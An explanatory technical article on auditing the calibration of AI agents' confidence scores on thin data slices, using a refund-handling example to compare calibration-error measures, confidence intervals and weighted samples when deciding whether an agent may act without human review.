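# Calibration Evidence from Weighted Data, and When a Data Slice Is Too Thin for Automated Action

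## Calibration, slices and the declared bound

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the predicted events happen. If it rains on about 80% of the days for which a weather service gave an 80% chance of rain, the service is well calibrated at that level. The same idea applies to an AI system that states how likely each of its answers or actions is to be correct. An operator can use that probability to decide what the system may do without human review, but only after checking whether it is well calibrated, and for which kinds of cases. This check requires past cases with known results, and there may be very few of these for unusual kinds of cases.

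Suppose an AI agent decides refund requests for a company, and some requests arrive in a less common language. The agent gives each of its decisions in that language a 0.92 probability of being correct. The company has 140 such cases on file. Staff checked all 40 that customers disputed and 20 of the other 100, which were routine.

| Kind of case | Past cases | Checked | Wrong decisions found |
|---|---|---|---|
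| Disputed | 40 | 40 | 4 |
| Routine | 100 | 20 | 1 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 5 |

The operator has declared that the agent's stated probabilities may differ from the observed results by at most 0.05, and that the data must show this at 95% confidence. The operator must now decide whether the agent may act alone on future cases of this kind. Staff found five errors in 60 checks, or 8.3%, which is close to the 8% implied by a stated probability of 0.92. With only 60 checks, though, the match could easily be luck. The checks also overrepresent disputes, because staff checked every disputed case but only one in five routine cases, so each routine check needs a weight of five.

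### Scores, outcomes and the gap between them

The *score*, s, is the system's stated probability that its answer or action is correct. The *outcome*, y, is 1 if the answer or action was correct and 0 if not. For a refund, a checker can determine y by rereading the file. An agent that takes dozens of steps is harder to mark because several next steps may be reasonable. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) therefore treats the score at each step as the probability that the whole episode will succeed. That score then informs whether to trust the agent's next action, abstain or hand over to a person.

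A system is perfectly calibrated if, among the cases with any given score, the share of correct ones equals the score. This condition, written E[y | s] = s, is the starting point of *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025). Nobody can confirm it for every score and every sort of case from a finite record, so an audit usually checks a weaker condition on a *slice*, a subset of cases such as one language, one customer type or one kind of action. The operator must define the slice in advance, because anyone who searches the results for a bad patch will find one by chance.

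Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, call a risk model calibrated for a subgroup if its average predicted probability matches the observed event rate there. The *calibration gap* measures the departure from that standard:

Δ = mean of (y − s) over a stated set of cases

The gap Δ is negative when the system is overconfident and positive when it is underconfident. In the raw tally for the refund slice, 55 of 60 decisions (0.917) were correct and every score was 0.92, so Δ is about −0.003. A gap near zero does not establish full calibration, because errors of opposite sign can cancel within the slice. Binned calibration error catches some of this cancellation by comparing scores with results in each score band. Because all the refund scores are the same, errors cannot cancel between high and low scores, but they could still cancel between large and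 small refunds, for example.

The *declared calibration bound* commits the operator to a calibration error of at most ε, shown with confidence level 1 − δ. The two numbers are easy to confuse in the example because both are 0.05. ε is the largest error the operator will tolerate, while δ is the risk it accepts that an unlucky sample will make an unacceptable slice look acceptable. The usual tool for handling that risk is a *confidence interval*, a range computed from the sample by a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, here 95%.

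Setting ε to zero would not make this rule usefully stricter. Feng and colleagues point out that a test of perfect calibration can reject a model whose miscalibration is too small to matter in practice. Such rejections would become more frequent as an operator collected more data.

### Doubt about a case and doubt about a slice

Many systems already have a different safeguard, a score threshold. The system acts on cases that score at or above the threshold, and a person handles the rest. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested such thresholds on a small language model, mostly with reading-comprehension questions. With their best scoring method and a threshold of 0.53, the system handled 62% of the questions without review and answered 95% of those correctly.

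A threshold deals with doubt about one case, and it works only if scores mean roughly the same thing across the cases it sorts. On the refund slice, any threshold up to 0.92 releases every case and any higher one stops every case, and neither choice helps establish whether 0.92 is accurate. The operator can instead withhold automated action from the whole slice and send its cases to a person or a safe default. This is what *refusal* means here, as distinct from a chatbot declining a request. The reason for refusal is the lack of proof about the scores, so it applies to a case scored 0.99 as much as to one scored 0.60.

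A threshold can fail badly when the scores are unproven. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the chance that an agent built on the same model would complete a software-engineering task. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before work began averaged 99%, but its agent succeeded on 22% of the tasks. A threshold of 0.9 would have let most of the tasks through. The failure can also be milder and harder to notice. When Alves and Vermeersch kept a threshold of 0.5 and moved to six question sets that their scoring method had not been trained on, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%.

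In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) ranked questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu together by a small model's score and sent the lowest-scoring ones to a larger model. The share sent on differed between languages by as much as 30.33 percentage points. On a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, the small models were often highly confident when wrong, and choosing questions by score gave no consistent improvement over choosing at random. Equal quotas for each language removed the difference in shares, but they do not guarantee equal accuracy. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), an earlier study of image and text classifiers, reports that a stricter threshold can raise average accuracy while accuracy in the worst-served group falls.

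An operator can use both safeguards if they check the slice first, because tuning a threshold is worthwhile only once there is some reason to trust the scores in that slice.

### From the gap to the error rate

The reason to care about Δ is that it limits how often the system will be wrong when nobody is checking. *Selective error* is the error rate among the cases the system decides without review. Over those cases it is the mean of 1 − y. By the definition of the gap, mean outcome = mean score + Δ, and therefore:

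selective error = 1 − mean score − Δ

If the data show that Δ is no lower than −ε, it follows that:

selective error ≤ 1 − mean score + ε

For the refund slice, the cap on the error rate is 1 − 0.92 + 0.05 = 0.13. An operator that approves the slice accepts that up to 13 decisions in 100 may be wrong, even though the mean score implies an error rate of 8 in 100. The operator should decide whether 13 is too many before anyone does more checks. When a threshold τ applies, the mean score of the released cases is at least τ, so their error rate is at most 1 − τ + ε.

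The difference can be large, as it was for the coding agents. A reviewing agent built on GPT-5.2-Codex gave finished patches a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% worked, a gap of −0.38. Someone who accepted every patch and trusted the scores to within 0.05 would have expected at most 32% to fail, but 65% did. The same calculation on the figures from Kaddour and colleagues gives gaps of −0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro and −0.34 for Claude Opus 4.5. These results cover only 100 tasks, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the gaps may be different for other tasks and models.

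The formula holds only if Δ refers to the cases the system acts on. A gap measured over a whole slice is the wrong one to use if the operator releases only the high scores. Rossellini and colleagues give a way to bound the gap among the released cases. They average the difference y − s over all cases, counting it as zero for scores outside a chosen interval. If that average stays within some limit c for every interval, the gap among the released cases is at most c divided by the share of cases released. With c = 0.02 and a fifth of the cases above the threshold, that gap could still be 0.10.

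Good calibration also does not guarantee a low error rate. A slice with a mean score of 0.70 can meet the bound and still be wrong 35% of the time. As Alves and Vermeersch note, a model that gives every answer the same base-rate score is perfectly calibrated but carries no information about which answers are wrong. An operator who mainly wants few errors can bypass calibration and limit the error rate directly. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, do this for a model that judges whether agents completed their tasks. They look for the largest share of cases the judge can decide alone while keeping the error rate among those cases within a set limit, at a stated confidence level. Their procedure uses only the ranking of the scores, so recalibrating the scores cannot change the result, and the result cannot show whether answers scored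 0.92 are right 92% of the time. In the refund slice, the two approaches coincide because the score is constant, so a gap no lower than −0.05 is the same as an error rate no higher than 13%.

### One-sided and two-sided bounds

The cap on selective error used only the lower half of the bound, because errors go down when the agent is right more often than it states. A *one-sided* bound therefore counts only overconfidence and requires Δ ≥ −ε. A *two-sided* bound requires Δ to lie between −ε and ε. With scores of 0.92, the one-sided bound requires a true accuracy of at least 0.87, and the two-sided bound requires one between 0.87 and 0.97, so an agent that got 99% of these refunds right would fail the two-sided bound.

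The one-sided bound is enough if the only question is whether the agent may act alone. Alves and Vermeersch call underconfidence the safer error because it sends borderline answers to a reviewer. But underconfidence also causes unnecessary reviews, and it matters when someone uses the scores for more than permission to act, such as estimating the cost of wrong refunds. The two-sided bound is the right one for those uses.

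Confidence scores can be too high or too low, depending on the model as well as the language. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight model families on multiple-choice questions in 15 languages. LLaMA3's average calibration error was 4.6% in English and 23.1% in the other languages, where its scores were too low overall. Aya, a model family built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. A one-sided bound would treat these two models very differently, although both miss a two-sided bound by a wide margin. Two other models showed little difference between English and the other languages. Qwen3's error was 12.1% in English and 13.7% elsewhere, and Olmo3 did slightly worse in English. The refund operator therefore has to check its own agent's scores in each language, because it cannot assume that they err in the harmless direction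 or that the less common language is the problem.

### Why the total cannot answer for a slice

Checking the agent across all its cases, where data are plentiful, can hide a large calibration gap in one slice. Suppose it decides 10,000 refunds, always with a score of 0.92, and 200 of them are in the less common language. On the other 9,800, it is right exactly 92% of the time, or 9,016 times. In the slice, it gets 144 of 200 right, so the gap is −0.20 and the error rate is 28%, three and a half times the 8% implied by the score. Over all 10,000 cases, the agent is right 9,160 times, and the gap is −0.004, far inside the declared bound of 0.05.

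Even if the agent got all 200 cases wrong, the overall gap would only reach −0.018, because a slice changes the total by its own gap multiplied by its share of the cases, which here is 2%. Collecting more cases in the common languages would make the total more precise but wouldn't help the operator learn more about the slice.

Large slices can also be miscalibrated while the overall calibration error stays low, if their errors offset each other. Kelly and Smyth (2022), in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, describe a cardiovascular disease prediction model whose overall calibration error was 0.74% after a standard correction. The model was underconfident by five points or more for younger patients and overconfident for older ones. Kelly and Smyth also prove that a two-class model can have no calibration error when measured by score but an average error of 0.25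 when measured by another variable on the same cases.

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, found the same pattern in synthetic records modelled on a commercial health-care algorithm. Read as a forecast of a patient's number of chronic conditions, the algorithm's score averaged 1.35, close to the actual average of 1.36 in the records. But the forecast was 0.78 conditions too low in a sick group that made up a third of the records, and 0.19 to 0.72 too high in four healthier groups. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) also reports regions of over- and underconfidence in language models that aggregate checks miss.

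The remedy is to check each slice separately, but each slice has less data than the pool. Of the 10,705 answers in the main test by Alves and Vermeersch, 164 came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Their best method ranked correct answers above wrong ones 88% of the time in the pooled data. On the TruthfulQA answers the figure was 62%, with an interval from 53% to 70%, too wide to distinguish it from a simpler method. Feng and colleagues observe that subgroups get smaller with every variable used to define them. An operator who splits by language, then by customer type, then by kind of refund will soon have only a handful of cases to check.

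### Three verdicts

A slice therefore needs three possible verdicts. The verdict is *approved* if the data show, at the declared confidence level, that the slice's calibration error is within the bound, *failed* if they show that the error is outside it, and *insufficient evidence* if they show neither.

The third verdict guards against the common mistake of reading "no problem found" as "no problem". Modenesi and colleagues warn that a group their audit did not flag may simply have a wide interval. They rule out errors of size t or more only when the whole interval lies between −t and t, and they list groups with too little data as untested. In an example from *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, the required pass rate is 0.85. An agent that passes 45 of 50 trials has an interval from about 0.79 to 0.96, so the verdict is inconclusive. With the same 90% pass rate over 200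 trials, the lower end rises to just above 0.85 and the agent passes.

Under a one-sided bound, the refund slice is approved if the data show that its true error rate is at most 13%, and fails if the data show that the rate is higher. The company refuses the slice both when it fails and when the evidence is insufficient, so the customer sees no difference. The company's next step differs, because failed scores need repair, while insufficient evidence may only mean that someone should start checking the 80 unchecked routine cases.

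## Which calibration error to estimate

The declared bound limits the calibration error to ε, but there are several ways to compute that error, and the operator has to pick one before looking at the results. The choice matters a lot when scores vary, but barely matters for the current refund slice, where every score is 0.92.

Suppose the company updates its agent, and the new version gives each refund decision one of three scores. The table shows how often these decisions would be correct in the long run, so we can ignore sampling error for now.

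| Score | Share of cases | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 25% | 88% | −0.10 |
| 0.90 | 50% | 90% | 0 |
| 0.70 | 25% | 80% | +0.10 |

The mean score is 0.87 and the agent is right 87% of the time, so the gap over the whole slice is zero. This is because overconfidence at 0.98 and underconfidence at 0.70 cancel. But if the operator lets the agent act alone only at scores of 0.95 and above, 12% of those decisions will be wrong, six times the 2% that the score implies.

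### Candidates for the bound

To see what cancels, an auditor can sort the cases into *bins*, bands of scores such as 0.9 to 1.0, and compute a gap in each. Write Δ_b for the gap in bin b, m_b for the number of cases in it and n for the number in the slice. The operator could then declare the bound on any of these quantities:

Signed gap: Δ = mean of (y − s) over the slice

Gap above the threshold: Δ_τ = mean of (y − s) over cases with s ≥ τ

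Largest bin gap: the maximum of |Δ_b| over all bins

Expected calibration error: ECE = Σ (m_b / n) × |Δ_b|

Squared ECE: Σ (m_b / n) × Δ_b²

ECE is the average size of the bin gaps, and it is the most widely used calibration measure in machine learning. Squaring gives large gaps more influence, and taking the square root at the end returns the result to the scale of probabilities. With one bin for each score, the updated agent gets these results:

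| Quantity | Value | Within 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | 0 | Yes |
| Gap above a threshold of 0.85 | −0.033 | Yes |
| Gap above a threshold of 0.95 | −0.10 | No |
| Largest bin gap | 0.10 | No |
| ECE | 0.05 | Only just |
| Square root of squared ECE | 0.071 | No |

So the same agent can pass or fail depending on a definition that the declared bound left open.

The quantities also need different amounts of data. The signed gap uses every checked case in a single average. If the system is right 92% of the time, about 113 equally weighted checks give a margin of error of 0.05 by the usual normal approximation (a later section covers these intervals). The gap above a threshold needs a similar number of checks, but all of them must come from above the threshold. If a quarter of cases score that high and staff pick cases at random, they will have to check about 450 to get enough. The binned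 quantities need enough cases in every bin.

If the main worry is overconfidence, ECE has another weakness, which is that a gap of 0.05 adds the same amount per case at every score. At a score of 0.55, that gap raises the error rate from 45% to 50%, but at 0.95 it doubles the error rate from 5% to 10%. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) proposes dividing each error by the error rate that its score implied. Its Calibrated Size Ratio adds up 1/(1 − s) over the wrong answers and divides by the total number of cases, so a calibrated system should get about 1. The updated agent gets 2.17, of which errors at a score of 0.98 contribute 1.5. The paper also proves that the ratio can be arbitrarily large while ECE stays below 1/N, where N is the number of cases, because a single wrong answer with a score very close to 1 barely changes ECE.

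The ratio detects confident mistakes well, but it is hard to use as a bound on a thin slice because one or two such mistakes can dominate it. In simulations with 100 perfectly calibrated cases, it exceeded its three-standard-deviation limit in 0.7% of runs, about five times as often as the normal approximation predicts.

### Binned ECE in a thin slice

Take a single bin in which the agent is perfectly calibrated and has accuracy p. In a sample of m cases, the share of correct answers varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/m). The average size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The expected absolute gap in the bin is therefore about

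√(2p(1−p) / (πm))

For p = 0.8 and m = 10, this is 0.10. The agent has no calibration error, but the average estimate is twice the declared bound.

These chance gaps do not cancel between bins, because ECE adds up their absolute values. If the 60 refund checks fell into six bins of ten, each with a true accuracy near 0.92, a perfectly calibrated agent would have an average ECE of about 0.07. Chance inflates the largest bin gap even more, because that measure uses only the bin with the biggest gap. With six perfectly calibrated bins of ten cases and an accuracy of 0.8, its expected value is about 0.20. Reducing the chance gap in one such bin to 0.01 takes about 1,000 cases.

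Using fewer bins reduces noise but can hide real errors. If all three of the updated agent's scores go into one bin, its ECE falls from 0.05 to zero. Binned ECE can therefore be too high or too low, and an operator who tries several binnings can usually find one that makes the agent look better calibrated than it is. The operator should fix the bins in advance, like the slices.

### Removing the bias

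For the squared version, we can remove the upward bias caused by chance. Let u = y − s for each case. The measured squared gap in a bin is the average of the products u_a × u_b over all pairs of cases, including each case paired with itself. For two different, independently sampled cases, the product equals the true squared gap on average. But the product of a case with itself is never negative, even if the system is perfectly calibrated. These terms cause the bias, so averaging only over pairs of different cases removes it.

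Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, simply leave them out:

debiased squared gap = ((Σu)² − Σu²) / (m(m − 1))

They then average over the bins, weighting each by its number of cases. Say a bin has ten cases with a score of 0.8, and seven are correct. The sum of u is −1.0 and the sum of u² is 2.2. The ordinary squared gap is 0.01, while the debiased one is (1 − 2.2)/90, or −0.013. The debiased estimates have to be negative some of the time to average zero for a calibrated bin, even though a true squared error can't be negative.

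Debiasing makes the estimate right on average, but a single estimate from a thin slice is still noisy. The method needs at least two cases in a bin, so it drops bins with only one. It also relies on the error being squared. Ordinary ECE uses the absolute value, which can't be expanded into products of pairs, so it has no equally simple correction.

### What data alone cannot establish

Debiasing also doesn't correct for errors that cancel inside a bin. The true ECE uses no bins. It is the average of |s − η(s)|, where the *calibration curve* η(s) is the chance of being correct at score s. If a system gives finely graded scores, an auditor may see each score only once, and one case gives very little information about η(s).

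Rossellini and colleagues give an example in which tiny changes to the scores cause a large change in the true ECE. A system is right on 75% of cases and always gives a score of 0.75, so it is perfectly calibrated. Lowering the score very slightly on every case it gets right, and raising it very slightly on every case it gets wrong, increases the true ECE from zero to about 0.375, because each score now identifies the outcome with certainty. A threshold of 0.75 would then release every wrong answer and no correct ones, but a bin that contains both scores would still have a gap close to zero between average score and accuracy.

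Real systems are unlikely to behave like this, but the data cannot rule out every such pattern. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from the position that nobody can estimate ECE without assumptions about the curve. Assuming that the curve is continuous is not enough, and the paper cites a 2023 proof by Lee and colleagues that for some continuous curves every estimator stays wrong by a fixed amount, however much data it uses.

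Scores that take only a few values avoid the problem, because many cases then share each value. The original refund slice has only one score, so its ECE is the absolute value of Δ. An operator with finely graded scores could round them to a few levels and audit the rounded scores, but the agent would then have to use the rounded scores in operation and would be somewhat less able to distinguish cases.

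Ciosek and colleagues keep the fine scores and calculate an upper bound on the true ECE. They fit an approximate calibration curve to one part of the data and use the other part to measure the average distance between the scores and that curve. They then add to this distance one allowance for sampling error and another for how far the fitted curve may be from the true one. The bound holds at the stated confidence level for any sample size. Limiting the fitted curve's error requires an assumption, and they offer two alternatives.

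One assumption is *bounded variation*, which means that the curve's rises and falls add up to at most some number V. If a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct, V is at most 1, because the curve can only climb from 0 to 1. The fitted curve is a step function with a penalty on its jumps, so in effect the data determine the bins. No finite sample can confirm the assumption. Ciosek and colleagues defend it by noting that training pushes a classifier towards higher scores for likelier cases. That argument seems weaker for a probability that a language model states when asked.

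The other option is to add a small random amount to every score. This blends neighbouring scores and makes the calibration curve smooth, whatever it looked like before. If h is the scale of the noise, the slope of the new curve is at most 1/(2h). In tests on film reviews, spam and images, noise with h of about 0.016 had almost no effect on how well classifiers ranked cases. The bound applies to the perturbed scores, so the operator has to act on those.

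A certified bound requires far more data than the company's 140 refund cases in the less common language. With perturbed scores, Ciosek and colleagues need about 10 million cases to get the bound within 0.01 or 0.02 of the true error. In theory that margin shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so a margin of 0.05 would take very roughly 80,000 to 640,000 cases.

Ordinary binned ECE often does better than these guarantees suggest. On three of the four artificial calibration curves that Ciosek and colleagues tried, it was very competitive with their methods. On the fourth, its error was large and did not shrink as they added data. An auditor with real data can't be sure which case applies.

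### An interval for squared ECE

Sun and colleagues make stronger assumptions and get a usable confidence interval from much smaller samples. They build the interval around the debiased squared ECE. Taking the square root of both ends puts it on the probability scale, and the upper end is also an upper bound for ordinary ECE, because the average absolute gap can never exceed the square root of the average squared gap.

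An ordinary interval is unreliable here because the estimate's random error follows a different formula when the system is well calibrated. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size if the system is miscalibrated, and faster if it isn't. An interval built for miscalibrated systems can also extend below zero, even though a squared error can't be negative. Sun and colleagues adjust the interval to exclude negative values and to include zero whenever the estimate is small enough to be consistent with perfect calibration.

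They tested this on simulated data with 100 cases per dataset and 1,000 datasets for each level of miscalibration. Their 90% intervals had valid coverage, meaning they contained the true value about 90% of the time. Intervals from the *bootstrap*, a common method that resamples the data to see how much an estimate varies, contained it far too rarely when the true error was small. Two other resampling methods had valid coverage but gave wider intervals. The results are encouraging for a sample of 100, although the simulated curves were smooth and the method's theory assumes large samples.

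The theory also requires the scores to cover their whole range and every bin to fill up as the data grow. A slice with a single score of 0.92 does not meet that condition, but it does not need the method either, since the signed gap is enough. A slice with 60 checks and a few clusters of scores is harder, because the simulations give little indication of how the interval would perform.

The method used to compute a confidence interval can change the conclusion. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, Sun and colleagues estimated a calibration error of 4.52%. The bootstrap interval, 2.97% to 11.30%, excludes zero, which implies that the model is miscalibrated. Their own interval, 0 to 8.27%, includes zero and so doesn't imply miscalibration. They suggest that if an interval touches zero, a provider can argue that its model is indistinguishable from a calibrated one on the test data.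 Approving a slice on that basis would repeat the mistake of treating a failure to find a problem as evidence that there is none. Under a declared bound of 5%, the verdict would be insufficient evidence, because the interval extends to 8.27%.

### Cutoff Calibration Error

Rossellini and colleagues argue that the problem lies in ECE itself. It asks for the right probability at every individual score, while most decisions only depend on whether a score is above some threshold. Their alternative, *Cutoff Calibration Error*, is the quantity behind the earlier limit on the gap among released cases:

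Cutoff error = the largest value, over all intervals I, of |mean of (y − s) × 1{s in I}|

Here 1{s in I} is 1 for scores in the interval and 0 for the rest. For the updated agent, the worst interval is around 0.98, with a gap of −0.10 and a quarter of the cases, so the cutoff error is 0.025. In the example with scores just above and just below 0.75, the cutoff error is about 0.19, so it detects the severe miscalibration that a bin would hide.

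Rossellini and colleagues call a measure *testable* if data can show that it is small, and *actionable* if a small value guarantees good decisions. ECE is actionable but not testable. The distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated model, another recent measure, is testable, but a small value doesn't guarantee good decisions. In the example around 0.75, the distance is tiny even though every released answer is wrong. Rossellini and colleagues propose cutoff error as a measure that is both testable and actionable.

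The decision guarantee applies to someone who acts whenever the score reaches a threshold and incurs a fixed loss for each kind of mistake. If losses are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the average loss is at most twice the cutoff error above the lowest loss achievable by remapping the scores without reversing their order. A small ECE would give a stronger guarantee that covers every possible remapping, including ones that release answers with middling scores and block those with high scores, but few operators need that.

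Estimating the cutoff error is straightforward. The auditor computes the average for every interval in the sample and takes the largest. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is within

(20 + √(2 ln(1/δ))) / √n

of the true value, with no assumptions about the curve. But for a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, this formula requires about 200,000 cases. With 60 checks, the margin is 2.9, which is useless for an error that cannot exceed 1. The 20 is a worst-case constant, so the estimate is probably much more accurate than that in practice, but the operator could not use this formula to prove it.

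Covering all thresholds at once accounts for some of the checks required. An operator who commits to one threshold has only one average to estimate. For the refund slice, where all the scores are the same, a comparable worst-case guarantee (Hoeffding's inequality) gives a margin of 0.05 on the signed gap with about 740 checks. The normal approximation gives that margin with only the 113 checks mentioned earlier.

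### Calibrated scores that cannot separate right from wrong

None of these quantities shows whether the scores are any use for choosing which cases to release. The *Brier score*, the mean of (s − y)², includes both aspects. Lower is better, and a decomposition by the meteorologist Allan Murphy splits it into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Reliability* is the squared ECE, so lower is better, despite the name. *Resolution* is the average squared difference between the accuracy in each bin and the overall accuracy. It is high if the scores separate cases likely to be right from cases likely to be wrong. *Uncertainty* is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate, and it does not depend on the scores. The decomposition is exact when all cases in a bin have the same score.

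For the updated refund agent, reliability is 0.0050, resolution is 0.0017 and uncertainty is 0.1131, which gives a Brier score of 0.1164. Giving every case a score of 0.87 would result in a Brier score of 0.1131, so the agent's three scores do slightly worse than a single constant score. Correcting them to 0.88, 0.90 and 0.80 would remove the calibration error but only lower the Brier score to 0.1114, because the agent's accuracy hardly differs between the three groups.

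The study of gated automation by Alves and Vermeersch gives a starker example. They compared several ways of scoring the same small model's answers, including a probability the model stated with its answer, a separate call in which the model judged the answer, and a small classifier trained on the model's internal state. "Ranking" in the table is the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

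| Source of the score | ECE | Resolution | Ranking | Automation rate at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.57 | 0% |
| Separate judging call | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.72 | 0.5% |
| Trained classifier | 0.22 | 0.064 | 0.88 | 85.5% |

The trained classifier has by far the worst ECE of the three, but it is the only one an operator could use to meet the 90% accuracy target. The stated probabilities had a low ECE because they clustered near the model's overall accuracy of about 80%. They took only eight distinct values across more than 10,000 answers, which makes them easy to audit, but no threshold on them selected a set of answers that was 90% correct.

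Calibration is also much easier to repair than resolution. Alves and Vermeersch applied *Platt scaling*, which fits an S-shaped correction to the scores without changing their order. The classifier's ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.006, and its Brier score improved from 0.16 to 0.09. After scaling, the stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.009, but their Brier score stayed at 0.15, hardly better than the 0.16 of a constant score.

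How far this generalises is unclear. All the answers came from one model with 2 billion parameters, and a larger model may be better at judging its own work. The pooled results also almost entirely reflect one dataset, where the answer appears in a passage the model has just read. TruthfulQA questions made up only about 1.5% of the validation cases. On those, the judging call scored higher than the trained classifier, 0.66 to 0.62, the reverse of the overall order, but there are too few cases to tell which is better.

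### Matching the quantity to the decision

If the agent will act alone above a fixed threshold, the operator should declare a one-sided bound on the calibration gap above that threshold. That gap limits selective error, excludes errors on cases that a person will review anyway, and is a simple average. The operator has to set the threshold before looking at the results, because the threshold that looks best in a small sample probably does so partly by chance.

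The signed gap over the whole slice is the right error to estimate if the agent will act on every case, or if someone will add up the scores to forecast a total, such as the number of refunds that will need correcting next month. Overestimates and underestimates cancel in this gap, which is harmless for a total but harmful when different scores lead to different actions.

Some operators use several levels of oversight, for example full automation above 0.95, spot checks between 0.80 and 0.95, and human review below that. They need a limit on the gap in each band, so the appropriate measure is the largest bin gap, with one bin for each action. Two or three bands need much less data than ten or fifteen arbitrary bins. Cutoff error suits an operator who expects other people to choose thresholds later, provided there are enough cases to estimate it.

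ECE therefore has a smaller role than its popularity suggests. It is useful for comparing versions of a system on a large pool of cases and for finding miscalibration that the signed gap misses, preferably in the debiased squared form with an interval. It is a poor basis for approving a thin slice for automated action. Whichever quantity the operator picks, resolution needs a separate check before anyone starts choosing a threshold.

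For the original refund slice, which has a single score of 0.92, the decision depends on whether Δ is at least −0.05. The raw estimate of −0.003 is well above that threshold, but it doesn't yet include the extra weight for routine checks.

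## Weighted observations and effective sample size

To correct the raw gap, each check gets a *weight*, w, equal to the number of cases it represents, which is 1 for disputed checks and 5 for routine ones. The weighted gap is:

Δ = Σw(y − s) / Σw

The weights add up to 40 × 1 + 20 × 5 = 140. The four disputed mistakes count as 4 and the one routine mistake counts as 5, so the weighted error rate is 9/140, or 6.4%, compared with 8.3% unweighted. The gap moves from −0.3 to +1.6 percentage points, so the agent now looks slightly underconfident instead of very slightly overconfident. The change comes from the disputed cases, which had a higher error rate than the routine ones (10% against 5%) and made up two-thirds of the checks but less than a third of the cases.

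The new estimate is less lopsided, but more than half of its weighted errors come from a single routine refund.

### Where weights come from

Operators weight their data for several reasons, and some of these change what the average means.

| Reason | Weight | What the average describes |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal chances of a check | 1 / chance of a check | The cases that staff sampled from |
| Test cases differ from cases in use | Share in use / share in test set | The cases in use |
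| Recency | Falls with age | A blend of periods, mostly recent |
| Severity | Cost of a mistake | Harm or money, not cases |
| Doubtful labels | Trust in the label | Mostly the cases that are easy to judge |

A sample weighted for unequal chances of selection estimates the same quantity as one in which every case had the same chance of being checked. This works only if staff chose cases at random with known chances. If a supervisor picked the 20 routine refunds because they looked odd, a weight of 5 would be wrong.

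A *density ratio* similarly corrects for a test set whose mix of cases differs from the mix in use. Suppose 80% of test refunds are small and 20% are large, but live refunds are half and half. Small ones then get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and large ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If the agent is right on 95% of small refunds and 85% of large ones, its accuracy is 93% on the test set and 90% in use. This calculation assumes what *IW-GAE* (Joo and Klabjan, 2024) calls covariate shift without concept shift. The mix of inputs may change, but for a given kind of input, each answer must be as likely to be right as before. If large refunds have become harder to judge since the test, reweighting the old results will not reveal it.

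Recency weights are harder to interpret. If the agent and its cases haven't changed, old and new checks estimate the same gap, and discounting the old ones wastes data. If something has changed, the weighted average mixes the old behaviour with the new and matches neither exactly. When the operator knows the date of a change, such as a model update, dropping the earlier checks is usually clearer.

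Severity weights change what the error rate measures. If an agent handles 100 refunds, 90 of $20 and 10 of $500, and makes mistakes on five small ones and two large ones, it is wrong on 7% of cases but on 16% of the money. A bound on the share of cases does not limit the share of money, so the operator has to declare which one ε refers to.

An analysis can need both sorts of weight at once. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. Each sampled item is weighted by its views, because the question is about what users saw. That weight is then multiplied by one over the item's chance of selection, which only corrects for the sampling.

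### Doubtful labels

Giving doubtful labels less weight seems prudent, but it shifts the average towards clear-cut cases, where the agent probably does better. It also leaves the labelling errors in place. A correction works better if the operator knows how often checkers go wrong. Let r be the share of wrong decisions that checkers catch and f the share of correct decisions that they mark as wrong. Then:

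measured error rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

true rate = (measured error rate − f) / (r − f)

With r = 0.9 and f = 0.02, the refund slice's 6.4% would become 5.0%. When errors are rare, f matters far more than r. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, 0.1% of views go to violating content and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. About half of its flags are then false alarms, and the measured rate is nearly double the true one.

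The correction adds uncertainty because r and f are also estimates. Estimating a small f precisely requires rechecking many decisions that the first checker called correct. Those rechecks should come from the same random sample and carry the same weights, because a convenient set of easy examples would understate the labelling errors if the heavily weighted cases are harder to judge.

### Dividing by the weights or by the population

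The weighted gap above divides by the sum of the weights, which statisticians call the Hájek form. The Horvitz–Thompson form divides by the known number of cases, N:

Δ = Σw(y − s) / N

For the refund slice, both give +1.6 points because staff fixed the number of routine checks at 20, so the weights add up to exactly 140. They would differ if staff had given each routine case an independent one-in-five chance of being checked. If that had produced 24 routine checks with one mistake, the weights would add up to 160, and the weighted number of correct decisions would be 36 + 23 × 5 = 151. Dividing by 140 gives an accuracy of 108%, while dividing by 160 gives 94%.

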